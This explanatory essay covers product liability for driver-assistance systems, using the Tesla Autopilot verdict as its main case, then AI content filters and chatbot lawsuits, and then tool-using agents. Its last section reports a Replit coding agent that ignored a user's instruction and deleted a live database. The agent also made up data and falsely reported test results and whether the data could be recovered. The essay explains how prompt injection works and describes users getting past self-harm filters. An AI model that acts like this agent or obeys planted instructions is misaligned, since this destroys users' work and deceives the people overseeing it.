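Early reports disagreed about the amount. The Daily Beast put it at $329 million, because it counted the share of the damages that jurors attributed to McGee. The verdict form, cited by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) in a brief supporting Tesla's appeal, gives him 67% of the fault, which leaves 33% for Tesla. The jury valued the harm to Angulo at $70 million and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. Tesla's share is therefore

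($70 million + $59 million) × 33% = $42.57 million

The $200 million in punitive damages is against Tesla alone and brings its total to $242.57 million. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial.

Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. A judge deciding such a motion asks only whether reasonable jurors could have reached the verdict and whether the trial was fair, not whether she would have reached the same verdict herself.

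### Would he have reached for the phone anyway?

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In its earlier motion to Bloom, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash because he was speeding, had his foot on the accelerator, and knew about the stop sign from driving that road every week.

Tesla's case is probably strongest on whether Autopilot contributed to the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. One of them, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other people do.

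The plaintiffs replied that Tesla only had to be a substantial cause, and that manufacturers have to guard against carelessness they can foresee. Tesla had good reason to expect this kind of carelessness, since its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said of drivers and Autopilot in 2018, "They just get too used to it." A week's suspension after three strikeouts would also very likely have kept Autopilot off that night, given how often McGee triggered strikeouts. He might still have bent down for the phone, but he would have had a much better reason to leave it on the floor if he had to steer.

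Tesla pointed out that McGee had his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash, which met its monitoring system's requirement. That may help Tesla on causation, but it supports the plaintiffs' complaint about the design, because McGee passed the car's attention check while looking at the floor.

### Features that other cars didn't have

Tesla also argues that it did what nearly every other carmaker did. More than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and Tesla counted only one, the Cadillac CT6, that restricted the system to suitable roads. The Cadillac's system was also hands-free, which in Tesla's view made it a different kind of product. Only four models used a camera to monitor the driver. Guidance from SAE, an engineering society, left drivers to decide when to use a Level 2 system.

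The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed on 9 July with three other trade groups, develops this into an argument about incentives. The Chamber argues that if Tesla had sold a car without driver assistance, nobody would have said it needed road restrictions or a driver-facing camera, but by adding one safety feature, Tesla became liable for leaving out others. The Chamber calls this an "innovation tax", which is close to Geistfeld's "perfection tax".

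In the trial court, the plaintiffs answered that Cadillac's system proved driver assistance could be restricted to certain roads, and that the NTSB had recommended such restrictions to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017. They said they were asking for a far less deadly car, not a perfect one.

One Cadillac is weak evidence of what ordinary consumers expected in 2019, but much better evidence of what was technically possible, which is what the Florida statute refers to. Tesla's own car is even stronger evidence of that, because it already identified roads like this one to cap the speed. The incentive argument also leaves out why the plaintiffs wanted the extra features. They claimed that a car that steers itself makes drivers less attentive, so the feature itself creates the need for a safeguard. A road restriction would have left Autopilot available on the highways Tesla intended it for.

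Tesla argued that restricting where the system could be used would deprive careful drivers of a useful feature and limit the data it could collect to improve the software. Losing a useful feature is an ordinary drawback of a usage control. The data argument is harder to defend, because some of the risk would fall on people like Benavides Leon, who had not agreed to take part.

Tesla has a better answer to the braking theory. It found in tests that none of the top-rated 2019 cars could have avoided this collision. Carmakers designed automatic braking to avoid hitting the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, but here the car hit the side of a Tahoe parked off the road. Tesla said the car had recognised the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", experimental software that records what it detects but can't operate the brakes. Letting it brake for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms.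 NHTSA had accepted much the same reasoning about crossing traffic after the Williston crash. But this reasoning doesn't answer the other two theories, which concern whether McGee should have had Autopilot on at all.

### Which risk was obvious?

The Chamber also argues that a maker doesn't have to warn people about dangers they already know. Every driver knows that speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone can kill someone.

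That is true, but the plaintiffs were concerned about a different danger, that Autopilot might steer toward a parked car without braking or sounding an alarm. McGee knew about the stop signs but apparently not about this danger. As with the roof in *Ford v. Trejo*, the result depends on how one describes the failure.

Tesla also replied that McGee never read the manual. Florida courts have held that an inadequate warning can't have caused the injury if the user didn't read it. The plaintiffs argued that the touchscreen made the warnings hard to reach, but McGee testified that he hadn't read the printed manuals for his other cars either. This habit weakens the claim that the warnings were inadequate, but it also gives little support to the idea that a warning in the manual could have replaced a safer design.

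### How much can a jury add as punishment?

Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. In product cases, the Florida Supreme Court has compared the required recklessness to manslaughter. Tesla and its supporters say a company can't be that reckless if it followed industry standards, warned drivers repeatedly and kept improving its safeguards.

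They rely heavily on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a state appeals court refused to let the family in another fatal Florida Autopilot crash seek punitive damages, because Autopilot was state of the art and Tesla had warned against misuse. Federal courts applying Florida law generally must follow the state's appeals courts unless they have good reason to think its supreme court would disagree. Bloom nevertheless left punitive damages to the jury. Fortune (2025) quotes her as writing that reasonable jurors could find Tesla had acted in "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit.

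The jurors may also have been punishing Tesla for an alleged cover-up. The plaintiffs accused it of hiding crash data, and Cummings told the press afterwards that she thought the punitive award was for that. Tesla denies that there was a cover-up and notes that Bloom had found no bad faith. It says the accusations, along with evidence about other crashes and Musk's predictions of fully autonomous cars, made the trial unfair.

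Even if Tesla deserved punishment, the punitive award may be too high. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The parties disagree about whether to reduce the compensatory figure for McGee's fault before tripling it.

| Method | Compensatory damages used | Multiple | Most the jury could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial court's reading of the Florida cap | $129 million | 3 | $387 million |
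| The Chamber's reading of the Florida cap | $42.57 million | 3 | $127.71 million |
| The Chamber's reading of the US Constitution | $42.57 million | 1 | $42.57 million |

The Chamber's reading of the cap seems more persuasive. In a 2023 tobacco case, Florida's supreme court compared the punitive award with the damages left after subtracting the smoker's share of fault. Under the other reading, a company 1% responsible for $1 million of harm would owe $10,000 in compensation and could owe up to $3 million in punitive damages.

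The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia took the same position in their own brief, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They asked the court to cancel the judgment or at least apply the cap to the smaller figure. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems had stalled in committee in March. The Eleventh Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

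### Why did earlier juries side with Tesla?

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California state courts in 2023. In one, Justine Hsu said that Autopilot had swerved her Model S into a curb on a Los Angeles city street. Tesla replied that its manual warned against using Autopilot on city streets, and the jury awarded her nothing. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had made clear the car did not drive itself.

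The second case, *Molander v. Tesla*, followed a crash that killed the driver and badly injured his two passengers. The plaintiffs sought $400 million, claiming that Autopilot had turned the wheel 43 degrees and sent the car off the highway. Tesla presented evidence that the driver had been drinking and questioned whether Autopilot had been on (Fasken, 2023). The jurors had to decide whether the system had a manufacturing defect, and after four days they found for Tesla.

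| | Hsu | Molander | Benavides |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hurt | The driver | The driver and two passengers | Two bystanders |
| Main complaint | Autopilot steered into a curb | Autopilot malfunctioned and veered off the road | Tesla let an inattentive driver use Autopilot on an unsuitable road |
| Result | For Tesla | For Tesla | Tesla 33% at fault |

The theory of defect best explains why *Benavides* differed from *Molander*. The *Molander* plaintiffs had to convince jurors that the car had malfunctioned, so they had no case if Autopilot was off or the driver turned the wheel himself. In *Benavides* the car largely did what Tesla had designed it to do, and the dispute was about whether that design was good enough. The court had dismissed the manufacturing claim, so the plaintiffs didn't have to prove that anything was broken.

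That explanation works less well for *Hsu*, which also involved a road that Tesla's manual advised against. But Hsu was the driver, so jurors could reasonably hold the manual against her, though not against two people standing beside a parked car. Bystanders also have a legal advantage over drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing. California would only have reduced the award.

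An innocent victim isn't enough to win, though, because the passengers in *Molander* were innocent too. The marketing evidence may have helped in *Benavides*. The order mentions a Tesla video claiming that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and Musk's 2016 statement that the radar should detect any dense object and brake for it. But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's claims. Nobody can say how much each factor mattered from three trials in two states with very different injuries.

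### A misleading name is not a design defect

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed that the names were misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but put the suspension on hold to give Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla disputed the finding but stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. In February 2026, the DMV announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licences.

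The DMV had to decide whether the advertising would mislead buyers, which didn't require proof of a crash, an injury or a safer design. Tesla could comply by changing its wording, and the car would still steer itself on Card Sound Road. A product could have an honest name and still have a defective design.

The name can still be relevant in an injury case, because it affects what consumers expect. The evidence for this in *Benavides* was limited. Cummings had no scientific study to support her view that "Autopilot" confuses drivers. In Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That share is small, but across millions of cars it would mean many confused drivers.

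Owners have also brought a class action over Tesla's "self-driving" advertising. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that Tesla has asked an appeals court to break up the class, arguing that there is no proof that every member saw the statement at issue.

In *Mendoza v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs combined the two kinds of claim. In February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across a lane of a California interstate, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let the family pursue a claim that Tesla had misrepresented the system, and described the name "Autopilot" as misleading. His ruling did not decide whether the claim was true, and no jury considered it, because Tesla settled on confidential terms shortly before trial. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) attributes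 the settlement, reported in September 2026, to Chhabria's ruling, although Tesla settled more than a year after that ruling and after the *Benavides* verdict.

### What other courts can take from one verdict

A jury's verdict binds only the parties to the case, so another jury could hear the same evidence about the same model and find no defect. Settlements such as the one in *Mendoza* establish even less, since a company may pay to avoid the risk of a large award whether or not its product was defective.

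It is also unclear which defect the *Benavides* jurors found. They heard three design theories and a warning theory, and according to Tesla, nothing in the record shows which they accepted. A carmaker therefore can't tell from the verdict whether to restrict the roads where its system works, monitor drivers' eyes or rewrite its manual. Tesla argues it should get a new trial if even one of the four theories lacked enough evidence, and the evidence for the braking theory looks weakest.

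Bloom ruled before the trial, and again after it, that jurors could hold Tesla partly responsible even though the driver admitted fault and the manual advised against using Autopilot on that type of road. Other judges don't have to follow her, but they can adopt her reasoning. The Eleventh Circuit's decision will carry more weight. If it holds that no reasonable jury could have found a defect, carmakers will have a strong defence in federal courts applying Florida law, although Florida's own courts could still disagree. If it only reduces the punitive damages, the finding against Tesla will stand, and it may never be clear which defect the jurors found.

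Another case raises some of the same issues. In June 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reported that the family of a 76-year-old woman had sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that crashed into her home. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that federal investigators found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The victim is again a bystander, but the driver's use of the accelerator was more extreme than McGee's, and Texas law requires plaintiffs in design cases to prove that a safer alternative was available.

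## When is a content filter's miss a defect?

The crash on Card Sound Road was one event, and jurors could ask what the car should have done there. A content filter makes millions of small decisions a day. Its operator knows before switching it on that some dangerous messages will get through, and can estimate how many. Proving that one got through therefore does very little to show that the filter was defective.

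### What one more catch costs

A content filter uses a trained model, called a *classifier*, to score each message, for example from 0 to 1. The software then acts on any message that scores above the operating threshold, a set cutoff.

Take an invented service that carries one million messages a day, 100 of them dangerous.

| | Threshold of 0.9 | Stricter threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages caught | 80 | 95 |
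| Dangerous messages missed | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless messages flagged | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 7.4% | 0.9% |

The stricter setting catches 15 more dangerous messages and wrongly flags about 9,000 more harmless ones, so each extra catch costs

9,000 / 15 = 600 false flags

Even then, the filter wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages. But there are nearly 10,000 harmless messages for every dangerous one, so more than 99% of its flags are false.

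A single miss doesn't prove a defect, because the filter misses some messages at either setting, but the choice of setting can still be a defect. Someone hurt by one of the 15 messages could propose the stricter threshold as a safer design, and under the risk-utility test jurors would weigh that design against the 9,000 extra false flags it would produce. How much the false flags matter depends on what the company does after a flag. The costs below are also invented.

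| What follows a flag | Cost of one false flag | Cost of one extra catch |
|---|---|---|
| The user sees a helpline number | $0.10 | $60 |
| The account locks for a day | $20 | $12,000 |
| Police visit the user's home | $500 | $300,000 |

Suppose an extra catch has a 1% chance of saving a life, and jurors use the Department of Transportation's figure of roughly $13 million per death prevented. The catch is then worth about $130,000. That justifies the stricter setting for the helpline number and the lock, but not for the police visit. (In reality the 1% would vary too, since a police visit might do more good than a phone number, or a good deal of harm.)

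The operator can set a different threshold for each response. It could show the helpline number when a message scores above 0.6 and send only messages above 0.9 to a human reviewer. If it uses 0.9 for both because reviewers are expensive, it has left out a very cheap precaution, and that looks like a design defect regardless of which message got through.

The odds also change when one person sends many dangerous messages. If the filter misses 20% of them at random, the chance that it misses five in a row is

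0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%

In practice, a filter that misses one message will often miss the next one like it, so its misses aren't random. If it misses a long run of messages from the same person, it probably has a blind spot that the operator might have found by testing.

### Unseen, ignored or never looked for

A dangerous message can get through because the classifier scored it too low, because nobody acted effectively on a high score, or because the company never set up a filter for that kind of content.

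A plaintiff's case is hardest when the filter didn't detect the message, because the plaintiff has to show that a different threshold or a retrained classifier would have been better overall. If the filter flagged the message and the company ignored the flag, the case is much simpler to explain to a jury, since the company's own software had detected the danger. If the company had no filter, the plaintiff can often point to one that the company uses for something else.

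OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has at least two layers of protection for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI trains the model to respond with sympathy and direct people to help, and separate classifiers block answers that go against this training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) disclosed a problem with each layer. Parts of the training can weaken in long conversations, so the model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The classifiers sometimes rated content as less serious than it was, and OpenAI was adjusting their thresholds.

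The weakness in long conversations is hard to defend as an ordinary limit of the product. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* points out that vulnerable users may need the safeguards most in those conversations. A test set of short exchanges, which is the easiest kind to build, would miss the problem.

OpenAI has since reported, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the share of responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. In a test on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged that its updated GPT-5 model met those standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. The other 9% of answers fell short, although the model should do better in ordinary conversations than in ones chosen to be hard.

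OpenAI tested giving a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, summaries of earlier warning signs. Safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These figures are difficult to use without the starting rates, because a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70% or from 70% to about 97%. OpenAI still describes recognising risk that only becomes clear over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

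These are also OpenAI's own tests against its own standards, and they measure the quality of answers, not how often a classifier misses danger or raises a false alarm. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries, which is its closest evidence on the harm from false alarms. A jury would need both error rates at each setting to choose between the two thresholds in the invented example.

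When a system has hundreds of millions of users, a plaintiff's lawyer could find many terrible conversations even if the filter were very good. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share has stayed the same, that is about 1.35 million people a week, and a system that handled 99% of them well would still fail 13,500.

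### The flags in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability on 26 August, the day the company published its statement about long conversations. They base the strict liability claim partly on consumer expectations, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises the theory.

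No court has tested the family's allegations. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did. OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations* describes the central complaint as a failure to intervene despite the flags.

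If those numbers are right, the exact threshold hardly matters, because even a company that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 occasions to intervene. The family's main difficulty would then be showing what OpenAI should have done and that it would have helped.

They also allege that OpenAI already had a suitable tool. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the company uses its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but allegedly chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that blocking was feasible, but weaker evidence that it was wise, because blocking someone in a crisis may end the only conversation they are having about it, a much greater loss than being refused a song lyric.

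OpenAI said in court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, and that a full reading of his chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid bypassing its safety measures.

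The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest one safeguard was working, and his earlier history is relevant to causation. But they also suggest the software detected the danger more than 100 times and the conversations continued. At some point, a company that keeps giving the same response has reason to think the response isn't working.

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that when a conversation was flagged because a user appeared to be planning to harm others, a small team reviewed it. The team could ban the account and might tell the police if it judged the threat serious and imminent, which was a further threshold beyond the flag. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

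That human threshold is at issue in seven lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and was negligent in not reporting it to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). They also call ChatGPT itself defective because it did not challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help. Even a perfect classifier would not resolve the first complaint, because it concerns a decision by people.

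OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option between doing nothing and calling the police. Since May 2026, adult users have been able to name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Parents could already receive safety notifications about their teenagers. The Raines' lawyers may well present such features as the safer alternative, since California courts allow evidence of later fixes in strict liability cases. OpenAI could reply that notifying someone helps only if the user has agreed to it and the contact responds well.

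*Raine* has not reached trial. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court grouped 12 suits against OpenAI into one proceeding and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. As of 1 December, families were still fighting over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026)).

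### Can words be a defective product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service" (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). A Florida case about another chatbot produced an influential early answer to the argument that such software is a service and not a product.

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and in ruling on that request, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

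In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida begins the analysis with section 402A of the second Restatement of Torts, which Florida has adopted. That section doesn't define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car and a chair. The third Restatement defines products as tangible goods but also includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar enough way to tangible goods.

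Courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products. They have rejected product claims by families who blamed deaths on video games and on Dungeons & Dragons books. Courts disagree about whether apps are products. In 2023 a California state court considered Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state found that particular functions of social media platforms could be similar enough to physical goods to count as products. A Florida trial court had already let someone hit by a Lyft driver sue over an app that had allegedly distracted the driver, because the complaint concerned the app and not any idea expressed in it.

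Conway made the same distinction within Garcia's complaint. Character.AI was a product as far as the claims arose from the app's design, but not as far as they arose from the ideas or expressions in it, such as the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Garcia's design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report a problem, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms.

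An age check and a setting to exclude indecent content are both filters, so under this ruling a company's failure to include a filter can support a product claim. It is less clear whether a filter that exists but is too lenient can also support one. The filter only sorts words, and a complaint that it let a message through is hard to separate from a complaint about the message. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design defects. But everything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design, so the exception for ideas would protect almost nothing if other judges took that reasoning literally.

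The defendants also relied on the First Amendment. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to characters in video games but had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything.

She never had to answer it, because Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026. AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI* notes that a settlement sets no precedent. A judge in the same state may soon have to decide whether to follow Conway's reasoning. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable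 for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

### Section 230 and the promise to moderate

Websites that carry other people's messages have a protection that carmakers lack. In the 1990s a New York court held an online message board responsible for everything its users posted because it had deleted some of the offensive posts. A site that filtered imperfectly was therefore worse off than one that didn't filter at all, much like the carmaker in Geistfeld's "perfection tax" argument. Congress removed this penalty in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

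The Ninth Circuit's *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc.* (2024) shows how much this covers. Yolo was an add-on to Snapchat that let teenagers send each other anonymous messages. It had ten million active users and, according to the plaintiffs, no more than ten employees. Yolo told new users it would ban people for "inappropriate usage" and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. The plaintiffs alleged that it never did either. Carson Bride, a teenager who had received many humiliating messages and tried to find out who was sending them, died by suicide in 2020. His estate and three other young users sued.

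The appeals court looked at the duty behind each claim. Section 230 blocks a claim if the duty comes from being a publisher, or if the company could fulfil it only by monitoring what users post. The plaintiffs' design claim was that anonymity made the app unreasonably dangerous for teenagers. The judges saw that danger as "the harassing and bullying posts of others" and held that Section 230 barred the claim. They rejected the claim about missing warnings for a similar reason. The statute protects a site even if it sets up a filter, "however imperfect it proves to be".

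In 2021 the same court did allow a design claim over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because the feature allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast whether or not they sent anyone a message.

The claims about Yolo's promises survived. A company's promise to remove abusers creates a duty to do so, and Section 230 does not excuse the company from that duty. Under this reasoning, a filter's documentation can matter more than its quality. A platform that promises to catch everything may be liable for what its filter misses, even if the filter is good, while a platform that never mentions moderation may be immune even if its filter catches almost nothing.

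The plaintiffs still lost, even though Yolo had stopped defending itself. The trial court twice refused to give them a judgment and dismissed the case in May 2026. *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up* (Goldman, 2026) discusses both rulings. The court found terms like "harassing messages" and "inappropriate usage" too vague to enforce, and it saw no promise to victims because the notices also addressed bullies. Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks this was obvious from the start and that the appeals court gave the families false hope.

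This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, even though users learn much more from specific ones. "No bullying" is too vague to enforce, but a court can check a promise like "we review every report within 24 hours", which makes it riskier to publish. Companies that sell a filter separately as a safety product face more legal risk in Europe, where courts must consider any failure by a product meant to prevent damage.

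Section 230 fits chatbots less well, because it covers only information that somebody else provided. Users write the abusive messages posted on Yolo, but a chatbot's dangerous answer is written by the company's own model, albeit in response to a user. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) treats the statute's application to chatbots as unsettled. If courts decide that it doesn't apply, a chatbot's developer could be liable for a sentence its filter missed, even if a message board with an equally good filter would not be liable for missing the same sentence.

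### What courts did in 2026

Most of the year's decisions on chatbots concerned procedure or temporary measures. In April, a woman told a California court that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until 6 May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). A court can therefore tell a company what to do about a dangerous user without first deciding whether its product is defective.

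On the same day, a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. A separate state case concerns her death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that both cases include strict liability claims, so federal and state judges could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot and conversations.

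Image generators raise the question of a missing filter even more directly, since a developer can set them to refuse requests for sexual images of real people. Four plaintiffs are suing xAI over deepfakes made with its chatbot Grok. The judge let them keep using pseudonyms, according to KQED. The parties have also argued over the terms of service, but the court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether Grok was defective or whether Section 230 protects xAI.

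In March, juries in New Mexico and California found prominent social media platforms liable for harm to minors (Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026)). These verdicts are only a partial guide to filters, because neither approach asks a jury whether a platform should have removed a particular post. The California litigation mainly concerns features that keep young people using an app, while New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about safety and failing to protect children.

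Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states brought separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October, and that many of their claims resemble those against Meta. State officials can often rely on consumer protection laws, so they may not have to prove that a specific missed message caused a death.

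### The case against stricter filters

People who mention suicide to a chatbot include nurses, novelists and bereaved parents, as well as people who have finally decided to tell someone how they feel. A filter that ends all of these conversations would have an excellent detection rate but might do real harm. In the invented example, the 600 people wrongly flagged all lose something, but they have no lawsuit, so a jury sees only the family of the person the filter missed.

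This is a good argument against responding drastically to every flag, but a much weaker one against showing a helpline number or, in Adam Raine's case, having a trained person read the 23 messages that allegedly scored above 90%. Human review does intrude on the user's privacy, though, because someone at the company reads things the user may never have told anybody else.

Free-speech advocates worry about what companies will do to avoid being sued. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls Conway's treatment of the First Amendment "cursory" and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* says lawsuits could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". A widow suing OpenAI over the Florida State shooting argues that the company can't use the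 First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

The speech argument seems strongest for platforms that host public debate. The trial court in the Yolo case pointed out that moderation is generally expressive, so a judge who second-guesses a decision to leave a message up may be interfering with the platform's own speech. It is harder to see what viewpoint a company expresses by continuing a private conversation about self-harm with a 16-year-old after its software flagged the danger.

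Automation may weaken the argument further. In a 2024 Supreme Court case that Conway relied on, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered what happens when a platform's owners use an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and rely on its output to determine what counts as hateful. It isn't obvious that a person has then chosen to exclude any particular message. Companies that use language models for moderation might therefore find it harder to claim that each decision is their own speech.

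Companies also object that some users set out to defeat their filters. No filter can stop everyone who keeps rewording a request, and it seems unfair to blame a developer when someone worked hard to get around its filter. Wilson Hood lost his case against Ryobi because he had unscrewed the guards from his saw.

But a person in crisis who tries to get past a suicide filter is the person the filter is meant to protect, just as a childproof cap is meant for the child who tries to open it. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT suggested a pretext that helped Adam get past its safeguards. If that is true, the product was partly responsible for the evasion. And when someone uses a chatbot to plan an attack on others, the victims haven't evaded anything. The user's persistence may reduce the company's share of the blame, as McGee's carelessness reduced Tesla's, but the company should still have tested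 its filter against people who try more than once.

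## When is a known weakness in a tool-using model a defect?

A chatbot's dangerous answer does harm only when someone acts on it. A model with tools can act by itself, so it can mistakenly delete a file or pay a stranger, and the user may find out only afterwards.

Developers call a tool-using model an *agent* when it carries out a task over many steps. An agent may obey an instruction that a stranger has planted in an email or web page. Even without such an instruction, it may delete or send something it shouldn't. It may also misreport what it has done, so its user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Developers have documented all three weaknesses, but the remedies differ.

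### The agent that deleted a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. By his account, the agent had also made up data and misreported test results.

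Nobody had attacked the agent. Lemkin's instruction was what the NTSB would call a soft constraint, because it worked only if the model complied. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. The company began separating the database that the agent works on from the live one. The earlier lack of separation looks like a design defect under section 2(b), because the safer design was familiar long before AI, fairly cheap, and possible without a better model.

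The false report is harder to deal with. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have lost the data for good. A warning to check the agent's work helps little when the user learns about that work mainly from the agent. A better safeguard is for ordinary software to record each command and list the available backups, regardless of what the model writes.

### An attack that may never have a complete fix

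Prompt injection is the hardest of these weaknesses to classify, because developers can reduce it but don't know how to eliminate it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the site's database carries it out. Programmers can prevent the older attack completely by sending the database its commands and the visitor's text separately. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

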